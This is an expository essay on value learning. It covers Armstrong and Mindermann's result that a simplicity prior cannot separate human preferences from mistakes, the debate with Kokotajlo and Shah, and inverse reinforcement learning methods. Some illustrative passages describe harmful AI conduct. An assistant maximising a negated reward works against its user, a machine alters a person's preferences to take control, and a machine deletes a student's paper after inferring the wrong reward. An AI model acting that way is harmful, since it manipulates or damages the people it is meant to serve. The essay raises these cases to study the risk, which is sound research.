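On the open grid with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for going north and −1 for any other move gives a total discounted reward between −100 and 100, so the largest possible regret is 200. Whatever the assistant does, some reward that fits the human's behaviour gives it a regret of at least 100. If the assistant always takes the same action in a given state, its regret can reach 200, because one reward that fits the behaviour assigns −1 to each move it chooses and 1 to all others.

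The planner in this argument plays the same role as the faulty sensor, since both turn a hidden reward into something the observer can see. A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper therefore saw little new in this part and advised them to emphasise their result about simplicity instead. Everitt and colleagues call their own theorem unsurprising, because if every fault is allowed, the signal has no connection with the true reward. The bound also applies only to the worst case. A reward for going north would be odd for a person to have, and a good prior might make such rewards so improbable that they hardly matter.

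### Three degenerate pairs

A simplicity prior is the obvious candidate for choosing among the compatible planner-reward pairs, and it avoids many other results of this kind. It gives each pair a weight of 2^(−K(p, R)), where K(p, R) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner p and the reward R. One might expect this to penalise a planner with a whole policy written into it.

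Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't, using three degenerate pairs that anyone can build from the policy:

- The indifferent pair, (p_π, 0), combines the planner that always returns π with a reward of 0 for everything.
- The greedy pair, (p_g, R_π), combines the greedy planner p_g, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with the contrived reward R_π.
- The anti-greedy pair, (−p_g, −R_π), combines a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward with the negative of the contrived reward.

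All three are compatible with π. The indifferent planner returns π by construction. Under R_π, the action π(s) earns 1 and every other action earns 0, so the greedy planner chooses π(s) in every state. For the last pair, the negative of a planner is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), so

−p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

The agent's preferences are very different in the three pairs. In the indifferent pair, it wants nothing. In the greedy pair, it wants to do exactly what it does at every moment. In the anti-greedy pair, it hates everything it does and always picks the option it likes least.

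### Why the degenerate pairs are short

A pair can't be much simpler than the policy it produces, because a program for the pair becomes a program for the policy once it includes an instruction to run the planner on the reward. The degenerate pairs, in turn, are hardly longer than the policy. To make this precise, Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations:

1. Attach the zero reward to a planner, giving (p, 0).
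2. Attach the greedy planner to a reward, giving (p_g, R).
3. Run a planner on its reward, giving the policy p(R).
4. Negate both halves of a pair, giving (−p, −R).
5. Turn a policy into the planner that always returns it, p_π.
6. Turn a policy into its contrived reward, R_π.

Chains of these operations turn any compatible pair into a degenerate one. Running the planner (3), wrapping the policy as a planner (5) and attaching the zero reward (1) gives the indifferent pair. Operations 3, 6 and 2 give the greedy pair, and adding negation (4) to the end of that chain gives the anti-greedy pair. Negation alone is a fourth chain.

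They call a programming language c-reasonable if none of the four chains ever makes a pair's shortest description more than c bits longer. The proof that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest is then brief:

1. Let (p, R) be the shortest pair compatible with π, with a length of K_min bits.
2. The first chain turns it into (p_π, 0), because p(R) = π.
3. In a c-reasonable language, this adds at most c bits, so K(p_π, 0) ≤ K_min + c.
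4. The same argument with the other two chains gives the same bound for (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π).

The proof holds however complicated the policy is. A full description of a person's behaviour might take billions of bits, but no explanation of it is more than c bits shorter than "this person wants nothing and just does these things".

Later observations can't change the odds between compatible pairs, because these pairs all predict the same actions. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with choosing between general relativity and a theory that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment can tell the two theories apart, but the choice doesn't matter much, because an engineer would get the same predictions from either. The choice between rewards does matter, because a machine that maximises one reward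 will act very differently from a machine that maximises another, even if both rewards explain the person's past equally well.

### Reversing the reward

The fourth chain leads to a separate result. If (p, R) is compatible with π, so is (−p, −R), since −p(−R) = p(R). Negation adds at most c bits, and negating again restores the original pair, so

| K(p, R) − K(−p, −R) | ≤ c.

An agent that maximises R and an agent that minimises −R do the same things, and the programs that describe them differ by two minus signs. Every compatible pair has a counterpart like this with the opposite reward and nearly the same length, including the pair that correctly describes what a person wants and how he goes wrong.

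Opposite rewards can explain the same decision even without the seemingly unnatural assumption that someone is minimising a reward. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. If she wants the money, she calls because Bob is unlikely to have the tens. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she calls because his confidence suggests that he has them. In this hand, the two rewards are exact negatives. Another hand, in which Alice knew Bob's cards, could distinguish these two explanations, but nothing Alice does could distinguish a planner-reward pair from its negation, because both produce the same action in every state.

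### A walker on the open grid

Suppose a person walks on the open grid, following the optimal policy for the goal with the fixed tie rule. An assistant infers a reward from this policy, then takes over and chooses every move to maximise the inferred reward. The person's true reward is 1 each time they enter the goal, and they start 21 moves away. As before, the run continues after the first visit, so someone who keeps stepping out of the goal and back in earns 1 on every second move. With γ = 0.99, the best possible discounted total is about 41.

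| Pair | Planner picks | Reward | What the assistant does | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | highest total | 1 for entering the goal | goes to the goal and keeps re-entering it | 41 |
| Indifferent | the walker's policy, always | 0 | anything | 0 to 41 |
| Greedy | highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the walker would make | copies the walker | 41 |
| Anti-greedy | lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move the walker would make | makes any other move | 0 |
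| Negated | lowest total | −1 for entering the goal | stays away from the goal | 0 |

Given the grid, describing each pair takes about 13.3 bits for the goal's position, plus the bits for a fixed program. The degenerate pairs need the position too, because the short rule for the walker's policy uses it.

With the indifferent pair, the assistant has no reason to prefer any move. If it broke ties by going north, it would take the walker to the top edge and stay there. With the anti-greedy pair, the assistant can still approach the goal, for example by going east where the walker would go north. But it never enters the goal, because in each neighboring cell, the move that leads in is the one the walker would make.

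The greedy pair looks harmless in the table only because this walker makes no mistakes. Suppose the walker wrongly turns south in one cell, which is directly south of the goal but not next to it. In the cell below, the walker turns north again, so once it arrives there it goes back and forth forever. An assistant with the intended reward would correct the mistake, but one with the greedy pair would go back and forth as well, earning 1 on every move. Recording the mistake takes about 15 bits, 13.3 for the cell and 1.6 for which of the three wrong moves it is. The intended pair stores these bits in the planner and the greedy pair stores them in the reward, with little effect on the total length. Armstrong observes that for people, too, complexity can shift between the planner and the reward without making the pair as a whole more complex.

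### How large the constant is

The result depends on the programming language. A language designed to encode the intended pair as "0" isn't c-reasonable for any small c, because turning "0" into the indifferent pair makes the description much longer. The definition of a reasonable language arguably comes close to assuming the conclusion, but whether an ordinary language meets it is a separate question, and Armstrong and Mindermann give some evidence that it does. For example, finding the action with the highest reward takes a loop, a comparison and a stored value in most standard languages.

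They don't give a figure for c, though, and only ask for a value that seems "intuitively low enough". The NeurIPS reviewer who wanted more weight on simplicity also asked for an upper bound on c, because the number of pairs within c bits of the shortest pair can grow exponentially with c.

The degenerate pairs can be within c bits of the shortest pair and still be longer than the intended one. If c is 1,000, the intended pair could be 1,000 bits shorter than all three without contradicting the theorem, and a simplicity prior would then make it about 10^301 times as probable as any one of them. The proof only limits the advantage that simplicity can give the intended pair. To conclude that a simplicity prior makes the wrong answer more probable, Armstrong and Mindermann also need to show that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate ones, which they argue for but don't prove. The result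 about negation doesn't need that claim, because the negative of the intended pair is about as short as the pair itself, although a language that made one of them a few bits shorter would change the odds somewhat.

The proof also applies only when simplicity is measured by description length. Machine learning practitioners usually favour simple models by other means, such as penalising large weights in a network. In a note on Armstrong's post, Shah says the proof doesn't clearly extend to arbitrary methods of this kind, but that he finds it suggestive.

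### Counting running time

Planning can take far longer than looking up a stored answer, so the result might change under a measure that includes running time. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann add the lengths of the planner and reward programs to the time it takes to run the planner on the reward. One version uses the logarithm of the time, as in Levin's measure. The other uses the full time and resembles KT.

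The indifferent pair stays close to the minimum complexity in both versions. Its planner doesn't use the reward, so it takes about as long to run as the policy alone. Any other compatible pair is also a way of computing the policy, so it can't be much simpler. For the invented chess player, the 800-bit checkmate test is a very short reward, but the pair also needs a planner that can turn it into moves. The length or running time of that planner adds to the pair's complexity.

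The greedy pair is slower because its planner computes the reward of every available action, running the policy each time. If the chess network needs 10^10 steps for a move and there are 30 legal moves, the greedy planner needs about 3 × 10^11 steps. This adds only about 5 bits if the complexity measure uses the logarithm of the running time, but if it uses the full running time, the increase is about 2.9 × 10^11, which is no longer a small constant.

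Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by also assuming that planners can read the program that computes the reward, not just the values it returns. They then modify the greedy planner to check whether this program has the form "run π and compare". If so, the planner runs π once and returns its output. Otherwise it compares all the actions as usual. The modified planner gives the same output as the ordinary one for every reward, and it reduces the computation needed for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs to roughly that needed for the policy.

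They only sketch the proof. When time counts in full, the wrapping must add no more than a few steps, since slowing the chess network by 1% would add 10^8 steps. The appendix also doesn't cover the negated pair. Reversing signs takes a step or two each time the planner looks up a reward, which is negligible when only the logarithm of time counts but could add up when time counts in full. So the extension is well supported for the indifferent pair, but for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs it depends on the wrapping adding only a few steps.

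Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward, and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude both pairs, but a mixture of the two can meet this requirement. On the open grid, a planner could ignore the reward in the western half and greedily follow a contrived reward in the eastern half. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that such a mixture may not be the simplest pair that meets the requirement, but they see no reason to expect the intended pair to be simpler.

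### Mistakes and welfare in economics

Economists had encountered much of this problem earlier. They traditionally infer what is good for people from their choices, assuming that people choose rationally. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin argued that even if this assumption is true, well-being can't be inferred from choices alone, because people may care about which options they had as well as the one they chose. Someone who always shares money when given the chance may enjoy sharing, or may share only out of guilt and be happier without the option.

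*Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008), by the same economists, turns this into a theorem. For any pattern of choices and any set of options Z, there is a happiness function under which every choice is rational and Z is the best set to choose from. One such function starts with a contrived reward, which gives 1 to the option the person chooses from each set and 0 to the rest, and then adds 2 to every option when the person is choosing from Z. The added 2 doesn't affect any choice, because it applies equally to all the options in Z.

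Inferring a reward is even harder when the agent makes mistakes. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin describe a common fear among economists that mistakes will become "a free parameter to fit any situation". Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem shows that this fear is justified if nothing limits the mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin answer the fear by arguing that every theory needs some assumption that choices can't test, and that the right assumptions let an observer infer mistakes and preferences together.

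Their main example is a woman who bets on a fair coin. After three heads in a row, she turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. If she values money the same however the coin lands, she must believe that tails is now more likely. Later, again after three heads, she prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since she expects tails, she must like oranges more than apples. Without the assumption about money, she might just enjoy betting on a change, and her second choice would not show which fruit she prefers.

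The method is to learn what mistakes someone makes when their preference is obvious, then use that knowledge to infer their preferences when they aren't obvious. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which treats Armstrong and Mindermann's result as established, describes similar work in machine learning. One study estimated drivers' skill by assuming that they didn't want to hit obstacles.

Kőszegi and Rabin also prefer the explanation that the person believes tails is due because it is "parsimonious". Armstrong and Mindermann show that parsimony, measured as description length, can't identify the correct explanation without the other assumptions. Economists who model sequences of decisions rely on such assumptions too. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rational expectations, under which people's beliefs about the environment are correct, as a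 strong identifying assumption. With a fixed model of choice and one further restriction per state, the number of unknown rewards equals the number of free parameters in the policy, |S|(|A| − 1), which is 30,000 on the open grid. If the planner is also unknown, there are more unknowns to infer from the same data.

Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that behaviour can show that someone made a mistake without showing why. A pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics, and would commit to that now if she could. When the time comes, she asks for them. Two explanations fit her behaviour. She may have failed to imagine the pain, in which case her later choice is the better guide to her welfare. Or she may have lacked the self-control to do what she really wanted, in which case holding her to her earlier choice would have been better.

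Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour that distinguishes the two theories, which is possible as long as each theory is specific about how people go wrong. Even a correct theory of the mistake may not be enough to recover the preference. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies agents that discount the future in ways that can make them change their minds as a reward gets closer, as people often do. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't provide enough information about the reward to identify the policy that would be best for them.

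## Whether the true reward could still be the simplest explanation

The degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest explanation of a policy, but the intended pair, which correctly separates what a person wants from the mistakes they make, could be even shorter. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann need their Conjecture 9, that the intended pair is not close to the minimum length. They argue for it but don't prove it, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, has defended the opposite possibility.

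### Why the intended pair might be longer

Armstrong and Mindermann describe the intended pair only as one that agrees with human judgements about rationality. They say a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem, because an algorithm could then search for the pair. Instead of giving one, they argue that these judgements contain a great deal of information.

The intended pair includes the size of every bias. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. To write down the intended pair, one needs to know how strong anchoring is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how prone a particular person is to it. These details are part of the pair because anyone who has it can compute the person's regret in every state, as measured by the pair's own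 reward. Regret is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs and 1 on every move for the anti-greedy pair, so only the intended pair gives a detailed record of mistakes. In an earlier post, Armstrong expected the intended pair to be longer than the indifferent pair for this reason alone, since the intended pair contains the policy and a bias for every action, while the indifferent pair contains the policy and almost nothing else.

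The intended pair also depends on judgements that could have gone differently. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. Even the order of questions can affect how people describe their own values. Two observers who knew everything about someone's behaviour might therefore divide it differently into goals and mistakes, and choosing between the divisions requires information that the policy doesn't contain.

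Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behaviour to the intended pair. Revealed preference, a method from economics, is the most explicit attempt, but taken literally it implies that people who fail at something wanted to fail.

### The hypothesis that the intended pair is shortest

Kokotajlo's "Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis" is that the intended planner-reward pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs about degenerate pairs, because those pairs contain the policy, and the shortest program for the policy may be one that runs the intended planner on the intended reward. The program for the indifferent pair would then be the program for the intended pair plus some extra code, so a search that tried shorter programs before longer ones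 would find the intended pair first.

Suppose someone on the walled grid avoids every cell next to a wall because they wrongly expect loose bricks to fall on them. Their policy contains thousands of detours, and their regret differs from cell to cell. But one line in the planner, a penalty for cells next to walls, generates all of these detours and differences. The shortest program for the policy probably already contains that line, so recording the bias adds little or no length.

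Kokotajlo answers each argument for Conjecture 9 on this basis. He accepts that the intended pair is very complex, since human behaviour comes from a messy brain in a varied world, but this counts against the pair only if something shorter generates the same behaviour. He also argues that a pair can contain more information than the policy without being longer. Many programs generate any given policy, so specifying one of them always adds information that the policy doesn't contain. In his example, a phrase such as "20 digits of 9s" is shorter than the row of nines it describes, yet it also contains information about how to spell "digits".

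The rule for joint descriptions that Grünwald and Vitányi report makes the disagreement precise. Because the pair determines the policy, up to a constant

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*),

where π* is the shortest program for π. Conjecture 9 requires the last term to be large. Kokotajlo's hypothesis makes it close to zero, because π* already contains the planner and the reward.

Armstrong compared the two descriptions to compressed files. A file that unpacks into two unrelated pictures must be larger than one that unpacks into the first picture alone. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the point in dispute, because under his hypothesis the biases are related to the policy. Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to compute the biases from the policy, but he counted the failure to find one as evidence that none exists.

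That evidence seems weak. If the hypothesis is true, a very short instruction identifies the intended pair: "Find the shortest program for this policy and read off its planner and reward." Nobody could carry it out, because K is uncomputable. Centuries of failure show that the pair is hard to find, but description length doesn't measure that difficulty.

### The parallel with physics

Kokotajlo also thinks the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, with laws L and initial conditions C such that L(C) = E. This problem has degenerate solutions too. The universe could begin as an empty void, with a law stating that E then happens, or the initial conditions could list all of E, with laws that do nothing. Both are barely longer than the shortest description of E. The true laws and initial conditions are also complicated and contain information that the history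 lacks, and physicists have not yet found them. If these points count against Occam's razor for preferences, he argues, they also count against it for physics, and few philosophers of science would accept that.

Armstrong replied that predicting events in physics corresponds to finding a person's policy, not to splitting it into a planner and a reward. He argued that physicists with unlimited data and computing power would have nothing left to work out, but someone who knew a person's entire policy would still have to decide which actions were mistakes. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also want to know what would have happened under different initial conditions, which they can't learn from a record of actual events. He is right about physics, but a policy already includes the person's action in every possible situation, so knowing the right planner and reward wouldn't improve predictions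 of what the person would do.

Shah agrees with Kokotajlo that the shortest description of a history may be useless for answering such "what if" questions. If splitting the history into laws and initial conditions does answer them, Shah would expect that to be because the universe really runs on simple laws that stay the same whatever its state. He would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that drove their behaviour in the same way. Without one, the shortest program for human behaviour may contain nothing recognisable as a reward. Kokotajlo concedes something similar. He expects that better theories of the mind will describe many components, and that people will then have to debate which of them a machine should serve and which it should improve on.

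### Ties that simplicity can't break

Conjecture 9 and Kokotajlo's hypothesis can't both be true, and no one has proved either. Both could be false if the intended pair is only slightly longer than the shortest one. In that case, the choice of programming language might decide which pair is shortest.

The negation result is proven and holds in each of these cases, so if the intended pair is the shortest, the pair with the opposite reward is at most c bits longer. Kokotajlo objected that this argument would make Occam's razor fail everywhere, because one can reverse two parts of any theory so that the changes cancel. Armstrong replied that the razor evidently works in other fields, which shows that this one is different. The difference is that a physicist who adopts a doubly reversed theory still makes the right predictions, while an assistant that adopts the negated pair works against the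 person it is meant to help. Kosoy's conjecture about unique goals avoids this tie only because her measure treats every agent as maximising something.

The person who avoids walls is a less extreme example of a tie. Perhaps they don't expect falling bricks and just dislike walking beside walls. The same penalty then belongs in the reward instead of the planner, but the total description is about as long and the policy is the same. An assistant who knows the walls are sound should take the short route if the penalty comes from a false belief, and the long route if it comes from a dislike.

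Shah expects a large number, N, of such splits, all about as complex as the correct one. Without a reason to expect the correct split to be simpler than the others, it has roughly a 1/N chance of being the simplest. Kokotajlo objected that many of these rivals are a simpler theory with some twist added, so a search for the shortest theory would never settle on them. Kraft's inequality partly supports his objection. If describing a rival means describing the original and then the twist, all the twisted versions together get no more than about as much weight under a simplicity prior as the original. So if the correct split is the shortest, its own variants can't far outweigh it, but Shah doubts that it is the shortest.

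According to Armstrong, people underestimate this problem because of their theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. It makes separating preferences from mistakes feel simple, and nobody can switch it off to see how hard the task is without it. Writing this ability into a program would be very difficult. His concern goes beyond the three degenerate pairs, which two bits of information would exclude. Other pairs that are almost as bad would remain, and anyone who excluded those too would have specified the intended pair by hand.

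One participant in the discussion suggested using what people say about themselves, such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising". But speech is behaviour, so the policy already includes it. The indifferent pair produces the same sentence. Such statements are evidence about the reward only if we assume that people often know what they want and report it honestly. Armstrong made a similar point.

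Kokotajlo himself suspects that description length alone is not enough. A short program could simulate a universe whose inhabitants run vast simulations of ours and write out a particular person's policy. Running that program until the policy appears, then reading it off, might be the shortest description of the policy, although it contains nothing like a mind. He thinks a prior that also penalises running time might work better. Such a prior would heavily penalise this program, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about the indifferent pair still holds when running time counts.

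Kokotajlo also considers someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, and does so conspicuously and to ineffective charities. One explanation is that he cares but has several biases that keep him from acting on it. A simpler one is that he wants people, himself included, to believe that he cares. Anyone who accepts the simpler explanation is using something like Occam's razor to infer preferences, while preferring the complicated one requires a reason other than simplicity.

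### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call such reasons normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and they can't be learned from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions, because people regularly judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree.

An appendix to their paper shows how one might work, using the poker hand in which Alice calls Bob's bet. Bob could hold any of 990 pairs of cards, and only one pair, the two remaining tens, beats her. The appendix gives two programs she might be running. In the first, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Her estimate is 989/990, or about 99.9%, so she calls. In the second, she estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%.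 His confidence makes the estimate low, so she calls here too. But the code suggests that she wants the money in the first program and wants to lose to Bob in the second.

This method uses more information than the policy, since it looks at how Alice reaches her decision. It assumes that the variable labelled as her chance of winning does represent that chance. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that finding the equivalent of such variables in a human brain is hard. The method also assumes that someone who acts when she expects a result wants that result. Without this second assumption, the first program also fits a player who hates money and always does what she expects will make her richer.

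Making the wrong rewards improbable may not be enough, as another of their appendices shows. Suppose a machine can alter the walker on the open grid, whose best total is about 41.1. The machine assigns a 2% probability to the altered walker truly wanting whatever it made them want. It could make them follow a policy with a two-move detour and want every move they make. The policy's total would be 100 under the new reward and about 40.3 under the original one. The expected total is then 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 40.3, or about 41.5, so the machine alters the walker. If the walker makes mistakes, the machine has even more to gain by taking control.

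### Learning the planner from examples

In Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, researchers tested whether a few weak assumptions would allow a program to learn the planner and the reward from data. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't exclude the negated pair, which predicts the same behaviour in every environment. They therefore added one of two further assumptions:

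- The person is close to optimal.
- The observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks.

Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Its structure is based on value iteration, a standard planning method that repeatedly updates the value of each cell from its neighbours. Because the network is differentiable, the researchers could hold the planner fixed and adjust the reward until the output matched the observed policy, or adjust both together. When they knew the rewards for some tasks, they trained the planner on those tasks and then inferred the remaining rewards. When they knew none, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

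The tests used random 14-by-14 grids where moves sometimes failed and seven cells were rewarding or harmful. There were six simulated demonstrators, each with a different way of planning. One was optimal, one could see only nearby rewards, one overestimated the chance that a move would fail, and one underestimated it. The other two discounted the future inconsistently, as people often do. One of these gave in to nearby temptations, while the other foresaw them and took a longer route. Each demonstrator also had a noisy version that usually chose better actions but sometimes chose worse ones. The observer received 8,000 complete policies. In tests where it was allowed to know some of the rewards, it received them for 7,000 of those policies.

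The researchers then planned optimally with the inferred reward and measured what fraction of the best possible true reward the resulting plan earned. The table shows their results, averaged over the six demonstrators in each group.

| Planner used to infer the reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to be noisily rational | 75% | 85% |
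| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network trained jointly from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Network trained jointly without that start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner for an optimal agent | 96% | 48% |

Both ways of learning the planner did better on average than assuming optimality or noisy rationality with the same network. But for demonstrators without noise, their averages were about the same as when assuming optimality. Training the planner on known rewards gained four to five percentage points with the two demonstrators who discounted inconsistently, but lost about five with the one who underestimated the risk of slipping. Much of the advantage came from not having to know in advance whether the demonstrator was noisy. The clearest evidence of learning a bias comes from the noisy demonstrators who discounted inconsistently. When the planner was trained on known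 rewards, planning with the inferred rewards earned almost 99% of the maximum, compared with 75 to 77% when assuming noisy rationality.

Shah and colleagues conclude that replacing an exact planner with a neural network hurts performance far more than learning the demonstrator's biases helps. This is true for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner earned 96%. With noise, however, the exact planner had the wrong model of the demonstrator and did much worse than the learned ones. The experiments included no exact planner designed for noisy demonstrators, so they don't show how much of the lost performance a better planner would recover.

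The joint method without a near-optimal start comes closest to the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the possible reward for every demonstrator, which suggests that they hardly depended on the behaviour. Yet it predicted actions best. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. The exact planner predicted only 26%, although its inferred reward earned 98% of the maximum. Accuracy is a rough measure here, because many cells have several equally good moves. Still, an observer who picked the method with the best predictions would have inferred rewards that earned almost nothing.

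### When the assumed planner is wrong

Shah and colleagues give an example of how assuming the wrong planner can cause harm. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because he underestimated the work, as people usually do. An observer who assumes instead that he overvalues immediate pleasure may conclude that he enjoys writing late at night. A machine acting on that inferred reward might delete the paper so that he could enjoy writing it again.

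Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes about the planner are harmless. They call a model robust to a mistake if every reward it can infer from the resulting behaviour is equivalent to the true one. Two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter definition, if they rank all policies in the same order. The results assume unlimited data.

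If we infer a reward by assuming that the agent is optimal, any mistake in that assumption can make the inferred reward wrong. Boltzmann rationality, a common model of noisy behaviour, tolerates some mistakes. Under this model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the highest total reward available after taking it and β measures how consistently the agent picks better actions. Even if the agent doesn't follow this formula, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. For the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about β.

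Random mistakes are therefore fairly safe, but systematic ones generally violate the condition. For example, a person who puts off work every evening takes the worse action most of the time.

The standard models also fail if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong rules for the environment. For example, the shaped reward with a potential of 100 in one cell gives a bonus of 99 for entering the cell and a penalty for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus and the discounted penalty cancel out, so an observer who assumes 0.99 can't exclude this reward. If the true factor is 0.9, the discounted penalty is only 90, and each visit gains 9. The best policy for the inferred reward would then be to step in and out of the cell forever instead of going to a goal worth 1. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor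 somewhat arbitrarily.

A preference for simple rewards can help here because the observer already has a roughly correct planner. If the observer knows that only one transition carries a reward, shaping can't hide it, and a wrong discount factor no longer matters. More generally, if the true reward is probably sparse and the learner always picks a sparse reward that fits, the model only has to be robust among sparse rewards.

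These theorems require exact equivalence, so a small mistake in the model of human behaviour might cause only a small error in the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines whether the inferred reward stays close to the true one. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, better models of human behaviour may be enough if small mistakes lead to small errors, but the problem may be insurmountable in practice if they lead to large ones. The same paper cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them.

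### Methods since 2019

Recent methods mostly no longer learn an unrestricted planner. They usually assume that the person is noisily rational and estimate one or more numbers that describe the noise. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives the person a separate level of rationality for each feature of the task, since someone demonstrating a movement may attend to some features and neglect others. The robot first collects ordinary demonstrations, then asks for more while directing the person's attention to the neglected features. The method assumes that the reward is the same in both sets of demonstrations but the levels of rationality differ. The researchers chose these levels using simulated human feedback, which in some of the tasks is similar to knowing the reward.

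*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies the idea to preference labels for language models. Earlier methods adjusted β for each rater or type of feedback. According to the paper, these methods treat rationality as a property of the whole situation, although a person's bias may depend on the particular answers being compared.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if an expert is only slightly mistaken, meaning their behaviour fits a reward close to the true one, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour, apart from the usual error from limited data. If the learner is wrong about how noisy the expert's behaviour is, only the scale of the learned reward changes. For example, an expert who is twice as consistent as the learner assumes appears to have rewards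 twice as large. The guarantee doesn't cover experts who never vary their actions. It also assumes that the expert's mistakes are small in this sense, which is itself a normative assumption.

Biases that the observer knows about can even make rewards easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent stands near a hole, with a larger reward in one direction and a smaller one in the other. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from its move which one it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows the agent is optimistic can therefore tell which reward it prefers, but one who assumes it is rational would misread the move.

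*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) aims to infer the biases themselves, using a model of how people's attention shapes their plans. Like the other recent methods, it specifies in advance the kind of mistake people make. Shah and colleagues recommended this compromise between learning everything from data and assuming a fixed bias in 2019. Researchers now know more about which mistakes are harmless and have more detailed models of some of them, but these methods still depend on assumptions about the planner.

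Another approach is to consider all the rewards that fit the feedback, rather than pick one, and choose whatever performs best under the worst of them, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. This is sensible when the remaining rewards are similar. But if the planner is completely unknown, every reward fits, and even the most cautious policy can lose at least half of the largest possible loss. So this method also needs an assumption about the planner that first rules out most rewards.
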